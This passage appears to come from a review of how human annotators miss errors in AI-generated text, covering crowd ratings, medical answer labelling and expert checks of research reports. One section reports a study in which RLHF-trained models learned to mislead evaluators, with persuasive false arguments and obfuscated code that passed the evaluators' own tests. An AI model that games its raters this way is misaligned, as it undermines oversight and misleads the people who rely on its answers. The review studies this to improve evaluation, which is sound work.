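| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd annotators rated the assertive responses the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers' labels gave the opposite order. Even if every error the crowd flagged was real, the crowd caught only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive responses, compared with more than half of those in cautious ones. Complex language made little difference.

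The researchers' labels are the weak point of this comparison. Their percentages imply that they found errors in 6 of 48 cautious responses, 12 of 59 baseline ones and 14 of 57 assertive ones. These counts are too small to show that the assertive responses contained more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing and couldn't be blinded to the tone of the responses, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

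But the effect of tone doesn't depend on the assertive responses being worse. If they had contained errors as often as the baseline responses, the crowd should have flagged them equally often, but it flagged them half as often. The crowd also flagged fewer assertive responses than cautious ones for misrepresenting the request (2.6% against 8.5%), while the researchers flagged more (19.3% against 14.6%). Annotators could find those errors just by comparing the response with the request on the screen.

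The crowd's low overall rates probably have other causes. Hosking and colleagues combined the workers' labels by majority, so an error that only one worker noticed didn't count. They paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. That left little time to look things up. But these conditions were the same for every tone, so they can't explain why the rate fell as the responses became more assertive.

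An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests one reason. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response the model had written to a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Fabbri and colleagues had suspected that workers' overall impressions influenced their ratings of news summaries, and this experiment is more direct evidence of that influence. A confident tone could affect ratings in the same way, by improving the overall impression.

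The instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would rewrite only the tone of responses with known errors, so that any change in the number of flags had to come from the wording.

### Training a model on approval

Human ratings are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to pass confidently worded errors, this process can make such errors more common.

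Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

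Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round, particularly those who simply agreed with the model.

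| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators' recall fell from 59% to 35%, and they were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The first column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a different mix of questions. A few gullible people don't explain the increase either, since error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setting.

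Evaluators checked answers to a question about whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. Evaluators rejected the untrained model's argument because its quotation didn't support the answer, but accepted the trained model's. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's. But the trained model's program was so tangled that evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, and it passed all of those.

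### Which errors survive

Training can lower annotators' recall even if the model never becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and annotators catch half of the wrong ones. Training against their labels penalizes the 10 errors they flag but not the 10 they miss, because the labels count those as correct.

| Invented example | Wrong answers | Flagged | Annotators' recall |
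|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Training corrects 8 of the flagged errors | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Training corrects 3 and makes 5 harder to spot | 17 | 2 | 12% |

In both trained versions the recorded error rate falls from 10% to 2%, although the true rate falls only to 12% in one and 17% in the other. The labels can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Correcting the new rate with the old recall of 50% would give 4%, still far too low. Recall therefore has to be measured again after each round of training, on the new model's answers.

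The evidence suggests that the harder-to-spot errors came from the training signal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy improved and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. That experiment used 160 of the original 250 questions.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the original training was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In a check with GPT-4o, the shortened text wasn't enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

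Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the text out deliberately, because people with little time can't check long passages either, but their paper doesn't mention it.

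The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least for the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran. They didn't retrain the programming models or repeat the human study. The critique weakens the finding about annotators much less, because people who had the full passage on their screens accepted 70% of one trained model's wrong answers, whatever caused those errors. Even the repaired model was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how many of its errors people would accept.

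### When a model explains its verdict

Reviewers in some of the relabelling studies saw a model's reasons before they decided, and those studies couldn't show how much the reasons swayed them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closer to an answer by giving each group different help. In their study, 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 each judged 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people, and half of the claims were true.

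One group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. A second group also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages and reached 73%. A third group saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same passages. This group reached 74% and took one minute per claim, while the group reading passages took two and a half. On average, the explanations saved time without reducing accuracy. But GPT-3.5 gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and the results for those claims were very different.

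| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Adding the passages helped only a little, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

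Asking three people instead of one would make the labels for these claims less accurate, though they would look more settled. If each person is right 35% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right only 28% of the time.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. The trained models in Wen and colleagues' study gave more consistent arguments for their wrong answers, which removes this clue. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often too, though they are also wrong less often.

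Showing people explanations for both sides of a claim reduced their trust in wrong verdicts, but it also lowered their accuracy when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could often argue well for the false side. Its explanation supporting the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers just repeated the wrong rank, when he was fifth.

Based on the figures in the table, explanations produce more accurate labels than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A good modern model would easily exceed that on many kinds of claim. But the remaining label errors would then be concentrated where the model was wrong, so a benchmark built on those labels would hide that model's errors.

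### More time and better annotators

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to read 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so they were skimming. Careful readers can do better, as shown by the people who set the correct answers without a time limit. The acceptance rates are therefore probably too high for unhurried annotation, but they may be too low for some of the ratings that companies use, since users of public chatbot comparison sites often spend about a minute on a rating, according to Wen and colleagues.

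Extra time doesn't help much if people spend it on the model's own argument. Si and colleagues set no time limit and found almost no correlation between the time people took and their accuracy (0.10). In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. Where GPT-3.5 was wrong, Wikipedia passages and explanations for both sides helped about equally, leaving people only a little above chance.

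The only subject specialists in the three studies were the students who judged programs. Specialists who already know the answer should be harder to persuade, but incorrect output from a verification agent has also misled PhD specialists checking research reports. The objection that researchers set their own reference labels applies mainly to Hosking and colleagues, because the other two studies relied on untimed readers, software tests and claims with evidence in Wikipedia.

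Model judges, like human annotators, can be swayed by tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one candidate answer sound more confident and measured how far the model judges' verdicts moved towards it. With the baseline method, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. One prompting method reduced it to 2 points or less, and another raised it to between 8 and 14.

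## Errors missed in long medical answers

In the studies of confident wording, people judged one claim, answer or program at a time, and many of these were wrong. Someone checking a chatbot's medical advice usually has a page of mostly correct text with perhaps one bad sentence. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives one of the few published estimates of annotator recall, the share of errors in text like this that annotators catch.

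### Building MDHJudgments

The MDHJudgments dataset contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about infectious diseases in children and about cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that affects the lungs and digestion. A language model drafted the questions, and a researcher picked the ones that sounded like a real patient or parent. Three models wrote the answers. The researchers prompted one of them, GPT-4.1, to insert a factual error into each of its 140 answers, so the dataset's error rate isn't the rate at which chatbots normally err.

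Cecil and Freedman cut each answer at its line breaks into sections, about eight per answer and 4,377 in all. Many sections were headings or made no claim. Most of the analysis covers the 1,741 sections that several people had read and all agreed contained a claim. Labelling then had three steps:

1. First-pass annotators rated the accuracy of the whole answer from 1 to 3, then went through it section by section. They flagged a section if it stated something false or misjudged how certain, risky or urgent something was, and wrote a comment explaining the problem.
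2. A model judge, GPT-5, checked the sections one at a time and gave a short reason for each verdict. Its prompt warned that errors were fairly rare and told it to be very confident before reporting one.
3. Adjudicators ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of which had conflicting labels.

The 20 first-pass annotators were employees or collaborators of the research team: eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on their own knowledge.

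First-pass annotators had disagreed with one another on 402 of the 834 sections, and only the judge had found an error in another 389. In 35 more, GPT-4.1 was supposed to have inserted an error, but nobody had flagged one. In the remaining eight, people had flagged an error and the judge had found none.

Cecil and Freedman recruited two groups of adjudicators through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The 21 medical experts, from the platform's general practitioner category, earned $130 an hour and answered from their own knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers had passed the platform's skills tests and earned $30 an hour. They had to find a trustworthy source for each section and copy the sentences that best supported their verdict. Every section received a verdict from at least one person in each group.

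### What the first readers flagged

Two first-pass annotators who read the same section gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. Flags were rare, which pushes alpha down, as it did for the invented annotators A and B, but the raw counts also show little agreement on flags. In 13,217 comparisons between two annotators, both passed the section 10,859 times, both flagged it 313 times, and only one flagged it 2,045 times. When one annotator flagged a section, a second annotator agreed only 23% of the time.

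The adjudicated labels suggest that first-pass annotators were mostly right when they flagged an error but missed many errors. A single first-pass annotator had a precision of 87% and a recall of 21% measured against the medical experts' rulings, and a precision of 75% and a recall of 20% against the fact-checkers' rulings.

| First-pass group | People | Recall, medical rulings | Recall, fact-checkers' rulings |
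|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 11% |

The people with the most medical knowledge caught the fewest errors. The comparison is rough because each group read different sections, but the gap is large. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the medical professionals relied more on memory, since nobody required them to look anything up. An AI researcher who knows nothing about cystic fibrosis may have to check a calorie figure that a doctor finds plausible and doesn't check.

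When recall is this low, the usual remedy of majority voting lowers it further. If three annotators each independently catch 21% of errors, at least two will flag a given error only 11% of the time, while at least one will flag it 51% of the time. Majority voting worked well in FRANK because its annotators were right about most sentences.

The dataset's error rate depends heavily on how the labels are combined. First-pass annotators unanimously found an error in six of the 1,741 sections, or 0.3%, while the average annotator flagged about 8%. After adjudication, roughly a third counted as containing an error.

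### The same judge at 2% and at 90%

Researchers often keep only the items on which annotators agree. Here that leaves 1,339 sections, six of which contain an error. The judge found five of the six, but it also flagged roughly 250 sections that every annotator had passed, so its precision was 2%. A hospital that tested the judge this way would reject it for false alarms. The first-pass annotators are perfect by definition under these labels, and a detector that found every real error and nothing else would have scored almost as badly as the judge.

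Cecil and Freedman then added the adjudicated sections to the gold standard, leaving out those on which adjudicators of the same kind disagreed. The judge's precision rose to 90%.

| What is scored | Gold standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Unanimous first-pass labels | 2% | 83% |
| Model judge | With medical rulings | 90% | 71% |
| Model judge | With fact-checkers' rulings | 90% | 80% |
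| Fresh GPT-5 runs | With medical rulings | 82% | 67% |
| Fresh GPT-5 runs | With fact-checkers' rulings | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | With medical rulings | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | With fact-checkers' rulings | 81% | 65% |

The gold standard may favor the original judge, because the judge's own finds went to the adjudicators, while errors that only some other detector would have caught were left out. To check this, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times with the same prompt, without adjudicating the new finds (lower rows). Based on the medians, the original judge had an advantage of 7 to 9 points in precision and 4 to 15 points in recall. The new runs' precision may be understated, since nobody checked whether their extra flags were real errors. Even so, Gemini, which had contributed nothing to the gold standard, had about three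 times the recall of a single annotator.

The judge also missed errors that people caught, so its labels alone wouldn't make a good gold standard either. Nobody adjudicated the thousand or so sections that both the annotators and the judge had marked as correct, apart from the 35 with a supposedly inserted error. If one in ten of the unadjudicated sections contained an error, the judge's recall against the medical rulings would fall from 71% to about 60%, and the annotators' from 21% to about 18%.

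### How far the adjudicators can be trusted

That correction would lower recall, but other features of the design probably made first-pass recall look too low. The adjudicators knew that someone had complained about every section they saw, and they read the comments. In the final question, medical experts who hadn't yet found an error were told to assume that the comments were correct.

Before the follow-up question, medical experts found an error in 65% of their rulings, said they would need to do research for 12%, and found nothing wrong in 22%. Afterwards, they found errors in all but two of the sections needing research, which isn't surprising given the question's wording. They also found errors in about a third of the sections they had first judged correct, which brought the final share with errors to 85%. The 65% may be inflated, since the experts could revise their first answer after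 reading the comments.

Some of these changes were improvements. One section listed greasy stools as a possible symptom of both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. A medical expert initially found no error in this. After reading the judge's comment that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't cause greasy stools, the expert wrote that their first verdict had been wrong, because the disease lies too far along the gut to affect absorption much. A persuasive but mistaken comment could have changed the verdict in the same way.

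The adjudicators also used a wider definition of error. Under the first-pass guidelines, a section was correct if it was accurate enough to share with the person who had asked the question. Medical adjudicators could rule a section's mistakes "too minor to matter", but these sections still counted as errors and make up nearly half of the medical error rulings. A first-pass annotator and an adjudicator could therefore have had the same opinion of a section and still have been counted as disagreeing.

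The instructions also differed on citations. The first-pass guidelines said that checking references wasn't part of the task, while the medical adjudicators' instructions listed nonexistent publications as minor errors. This mismatch probably matters less than it seems. The medical adjudicators classified 28% to 29% of the comments from students and AI researchers as being about citations, but only 16% of the judge's, so leaving citations out might remove a larger share of the annotators' finds than of the judge's.

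As a rough calculation, suppose that we count only the errors that medical experts first called major, which make up 35 of every 85 error rulings, and that every error the first-pass annotators caught was one of these. The annotators' recall would then be about 51%. Even on these assumptions, which strongly favour them, they would have missed about half of the major errors in the pool, if the adjudicators were right about those errors.

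That last condition is hard to check. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the 114 sections they both judged, but alpha was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.27. For 203 sections with two fact-checkers, agreement was 67% and alpha about 0.15. "No error" was the rare verdict, and when one medical expert cleared a section, the other agreed only 15% of the time, barely more than chance. If a group calls nearly everything an error, any first-pass annotator's recall will look low, because it will approach the share of disputed sections that the annotator flagged, which was about 17%.

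The fact-checkers' judgments are better evidence, because they had to produce a source. They cleared more sections than the medical experts did (172 against 120), and first-pass recall was still only 20%. But a source doesn't always show whether a claim is true. One answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a disease spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found no mention of this on hospital websites and ruled it a fabrication, treating a list of common symptoms as if it were complete. The medical expert called it a possible complication.

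Agreement on the verdict can also hide a disagreement about the facts. An answer about a 14-year-old with cystic fibrosis said that patients need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The judge objected to this figure, to the description of some nutrition drinks and to a vitamin product. The fact-checker found a children's hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers need 30% to 50% more calories than usual. The medical expert wrote that many children need two to three times as much, which matches the answer's figure. The fact-checker and the expert both ruled that the section contained a major error.

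Across the whole pool, the medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of sections, while the judge and fact-checkers agreed on 77%. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the judge may work more like someone looking things up than a clinician drawing on experience. The fact-checkers had also read the judge's comments, which may have raised their agreement with it. A sample of unflagged sections, shown without comments, would have helped here, as in the relabelling studies.

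### One rating for a whole answer

Many studies collect only a verdict on the whole answer, which is quicker. In MDHJudgments, first-pass ratings of whole answers, where higher means more accurate, had a correlation of −0.39 with the share of sections containing an error. The ratings therefore account for about 15% of the variation in that share.

Most of the longer answers that received the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. When an answer had only one or two sections and every section was wrong, the most common rating was "fully accurate."

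These figures combine two effects. Rating a whole answer loses detail, and the annotators had missed most of the errors that the adjudicators later confirmed. The correlation might have been much stronger if the annotators had rated the answers again after reading the adjudicated sections. The weak correlation is still a reason for caution about datasets in which one person rates each answer once, because those ratings have both problems.

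### The check on MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge on MedExpert, a dataset another team published in 2025, to see whether the pattern was limited to their own annotators. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), practising clinicians wrote the dataset's 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five models answered each one. Annotators marked sentences containing factual errors. Medical adjudicators then reviewed 124 sections where the judge and the published labels differed.

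| Disagreement | Sections reviewed | Adjudicator found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it, MedExpert didn't | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| MedExpert flagged it, judge didn't | 59 | 32 (54%) |

Some of the 51 errors that the original annotators had missed were trivial. One answer said that a woman having an amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen, usually lies with her feet in stirrups. Another error was potentially dangerous because it described bleeding after the procedure as normal, when it's a reason to call a clinician. MedExpert's annotators were looking for errors that could harm a patient, so they may have noticed the error about stirrups and chosen not to mark it. Cecil and Freedman say their check isn't an audit of MedExpert under its own rules.

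The table also shows that the adjudicators rejected 27 of the 59 errors that only MedExpert's annotators had recorded. In one case, the annotator objected that a scan at 20 weeks can't detect every abnormality, and the adjudicator replied that the answer had never claimed it could. The adjudicators therefore didn't accept every comment automatically, which makes their other rulings more credible. However, they accepted a larger share of the judge's comments than of the clinicians'. The judge may have been right more often, or its full-sentence reasons may have been more convincing than a clinician's brief note. The judge had also passed all 59 cases, so they probably included more doubtful errors than a random sample would.

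The review found that a second team's annotators, working under different instructions, also missed errors that medical adjudicators confirmed. The 78% doesn't measure MedExpert's recall, because the review covered only disagreements.

### More readers or smaller units

Earlier work also found low recall in individual annotators. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a method in which crowdworkers mark and explain errors in a paragraph of news text. In pilot studies, each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any particular error, although most of what workers marked was a real problem. So Dou and colleagues had ten workers, who had each passed a paid $40 training course and test, read every paragraph. Each reading cost $3.50, so the labels for about 100 words cost $35.

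They then compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. For text that strayed from the prompt, a single worker's precision was 88% and recall 31%. For errors of general knowledge, such as naming Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan, precision was 22% and recall 3%. The description of single annotators as precise but incomplete therefore fits some kinds of error much better than others. The scoring was also harsh on individual workers, because a worker who alone spotted a real error got no credit for it, and the other nine workers' false alarms counted as errors the worker had missed.

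Ten readers would also help in MDHJudgments if their misses were independent. With a recall of 21% each, at least one of the ten would catch a given error 91% of the time. But their misses are unlikely to be independent for errors that most people find plausible, and someone would still have to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

Judging a text in smaller units makes it harder to skip a claim. *LongEval* tested this on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged more than 200 words. Three annotators scored the faithfulness of each summary as a whole, and three judged every clause, with the share of supported clauses as the score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-based scores.

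The smaller spread doesn't prove that annotators agreed on the errors. Two people who each reject three of 30 clauses both give a score of 90, even if they reject different clauses. Averaging many yes-or-no judgements also tends to produce steadier scores than a single overall impression. These scores are useful for comparing systems, which both methods ranked in the same order, but they are weak evidence of recall.

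The same applies to *LongEval*'s suggestion to save money by having annotators judge a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked summaries much as full annotation did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Someone who reads half the clauses will find, on average, at most half the errors, and so will miss a medical answer's one dangerous sentence at least half the time. *LongEval* acknowledges that partial annotation may work poorly when errors are few, which wasn't a problem with the error-filled summaries of 2023. It also ruled out units smaller than clauses, such as single names and numbers, because of the cost.

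### Fatigue and length

Tiredness is an obvious explanation for missed errors, and researchers often plan for it. Dou and colleagues kept their texts to one paragraph partly because longer ones are harder for crowdworkers to assess. Cecil and Freedman gave adjudicators only a few sections at a time. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a simulation that assumes annotators begin to tire after about 50 labels and, in its worked example, get 2% worse at each further step. None of these choices measures fatigue. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a tired annotator's slip from a real difference of opinion. Their data are public, so someone could check whether recall falls towards the end of long answers.

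The most detailed recent measurement comes from sentiment labels rather than error annotations. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The software recorded the time of every label. Agreement between the students, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

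As the work went on, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. The effect is small. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, while putting the dataset's labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6. Speed didn't explain the decline in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable.

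Agreement depended most on timing. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but all three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they were probably working at the same time, perhaps in the same room, and could have talked. The later batches also fell in a period of exams and deadlines and took weeks instead of days. The study therefore shows that agreement declined over a long project, but not that tiredness caused the decline. It also can't show that the students' labels became less accurate, because it measured agreement on sentiment, which has no known right answer.

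Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, with kappa between 0.73 and 0.77 in every group. But the longest group began at 16 words or word pieces, which is far shorter than a chatbot's medical answer.

Within a single long text, practice can speed annotators up more than tiredness slows them down. In *LongEval*, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds over all clauses, apparently because they had come to know the source. They may speed up less when fact-checking a medical answer, because each section can require a new search.

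Length can also produce false alarms. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and many marked too much. The paper suggests that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the long source may have marked it as an error, but it didn't test this.

If annotators' recall falls as answers get longer, comparisons of short and long answers will understate the difference in error rates. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models add more speculative details as their answers grow, and make more factual errors as a result. Oversight was one cause of disagreement among its human fact-checkers. For example, some missed that Antonio Gasalla had won a Konex Award. Suppose the true error rate rises from 10% of claims in short answers to 20% in long ones,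 while recall falls from 60% to 30%. If annotators raised no false alarms, they would record a 6% error rate in both.

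## PhD specialists checking research reports with planted errors

Cecil and Freedman measured how many medical errors their annotators missed by comparing their judgments with those of adjudicators, who could be wrong too. Researchers can avoid that problem by making some statements false, hiding them among the statements that annotators have to check, and counting how often the annotators catch them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used this method on deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write after searching the web and reading papers. Even PhD students checking reports on their own specialities missed many of the planted errors.

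### Altering real sentences

A deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that checking one difficult statement could take hours, because the annotator had to find several technical papers and combine their evidence. They labelled whole sentences because splitting them into smaller claims can introduce mistakes and because they wanted the labels to work with future checkers. A sentence is supported if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. If a reliable source refutes one part, the whole sentence is contradictory, and if the evidence for one part is missing or unclear, the sentence is inconclusive. For scoring, Huang and colleagues counted both contradictory and inconclusive sentences as unsupported.

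The hidden test claims were real sentences from the reports, altered to imitate mistakes that research agents made in the pilot. These mistakes fall into 22 kinds, grouped by the stage of research at which they happen. Collection errors concern the sources, analysis errors concern the sources' findings, and generalization errors extend a finding beyond its evidence.

| Stage | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
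|---|---|---|
| Collection | Guo et al. (2025) describe mobile pieces of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance in soil, and Forsberg et al. (2012) describe less mobile resistance genes | The two papers swap places |
| Analysis | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells in typical human-impacted soils | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalization | Among 245 Duolingo learners, "grit" was one of the factors associated with better listening scores | Grit was the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age |

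Each altered sentence sounds plausible unless the reader checks the papers. For example, both of the swapped papers deal with resistance genes in soil, so a specialist who knows of both findings could easily miss that the names are switched.

Planting an error takes much less work than checking an ordinary sentence, since researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by hand for every planted error. A change could occasionally correct a sentence instead, if the agent had already mixed up the two papers, but this was probably rare. About a month after the main annotation, the specialists were shown how the test claims had been made and accepted 142 of the 143 intended answers.

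A smaller worry is that the altered sentences in the published examples about soil bacteria and Duolingo lack the web links that the originals had. If the specialists saw the sentences in that form, the missing links could have revealed some of the errors.

Huang and colleagues mixed some sound claims in with the planted errors to test whether annotators would reject those too. They picked narrow claims, such as a specific statistic, that had an explicit citation. A language model and then a person confirmed that the citation supported each claim. These claims are probably easier to check than the average sound claim in a research report, because an annotator can often settle them by opening one link.

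### Matching specialists to reports

Huang and colleagues recruited enrolled PhD students through universities and required first-author publications and reviewing experience in the relevant area. They preferred students to professors because senior researchers in their pilot had often paid less attention to fine detail. Each student wrote six research questions on narrow topics they had published on or knew well. Three agents, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each wrote two reports on these questions. For each agent, the student chose the report they felt most confident checking. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

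The test set has 15 reports, which implies five specialists at three reports each. One careless or overconfident specialist could therefore have noticeably changed the results.

Only one specialist checked each report. In the pilot, a specialist in training language models was slower and less accurate with a report about how those models retrieve documents, although both topics belong to the same field. Second annotators from slightly different specialities also tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. Huang and colleagues therefore relied on the hidden test claims instead of agreement between annotators. They told the specialists that hidden tests existed and that full pay, about $30 an hour on average, depended on passing them.

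Nobody could check every sentence, so the team sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring important and doubtful ones. They scored each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the report's main argument) and set a quota for each level. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, they gave claims flagged by an automatic checker a higher chance of selection. For example, if the checker flagged 10 of the 40 claims at one level and each flagged claim had three times the weight of an unflagged one, the first claim drawn would have a 50% chance of being flagged, instead of 25% with equal weights.

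This makes good use of scarce expert time, but it also means that the sample contains a higher share of errors than the reports do. In the test part, 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of claims in AI-written financial research could not be verified from their citations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reports differ and a claim can be true even if its citation is wrong, but the lower rate suggests that the 27% partly reflects the sampling.

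### What an accuracy of 60.8% means

The test part contains 621 claims, of which 120 are planted errors, 23 are sound test claims and 478 are ordinary claims. Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 planted errors and sound test claims (60.8%), although they reported high confidence in their answers.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 120 (84%). The specialists did worse because they accepted many of the 120 planted errors. They missed between 33 (28%), if they were wrong about all 23 sound claims, and 56 (47%), if they were right about all of them. The true figure is probably near 47% because the sound claims were chosen to be easy.

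The 60.8% accuracy mostly reflects how many planted errors the specialists caught, because five out of six test claims were false. Specialists who assume that a report is largely correct will do badly on such a set, so the score doesn't mean that about four in ten labels in an ordinary expert-labelled dataset are wrong. If the specialists wrongly rejected 10% of sound claims, they caught about 55% of the planted errors. On ordinary claims, of which 27% are unsupported, the same people would then be right about 81% of the time if real errors were as hard to spot as planted ones, compared with 73% for passing every claim unread.

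The specialists also had limited time. The whole dataset, including 323 claims from computer science reports that the team annotated in-house, took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test reports, the first pass took 65.5% of the time. If that share holds for the whole dataset, the first pass took about 17 minutes per claim, far less than the hours that Huang and colleagues say a difficult claim can require. At $30 an hour, that is about $8 per claim, compared with the roughly $0.60 per sentence that Malaviya and colleagues paid their specialists. More time might have helped, but it would have added a lot to the cost of an already expensive dataset.

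The freelancers in *LongEval* did much better than the specialists on a test with planted errors, but they had the source text in front of them. The specialists had to find their sources in the published literature, and they could not notice that a paper contradicted a claim unless they knew the paper existed.

### Referees and planted errors

Medical journals have tested their referees in much the same way. In 1998, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from referees, or making referees sign their reports, didn't help them find more. One group didn't know about the experiment, and its results were similar. That makes it less likely that knowing they are in a study greatly changes how hard referees try.

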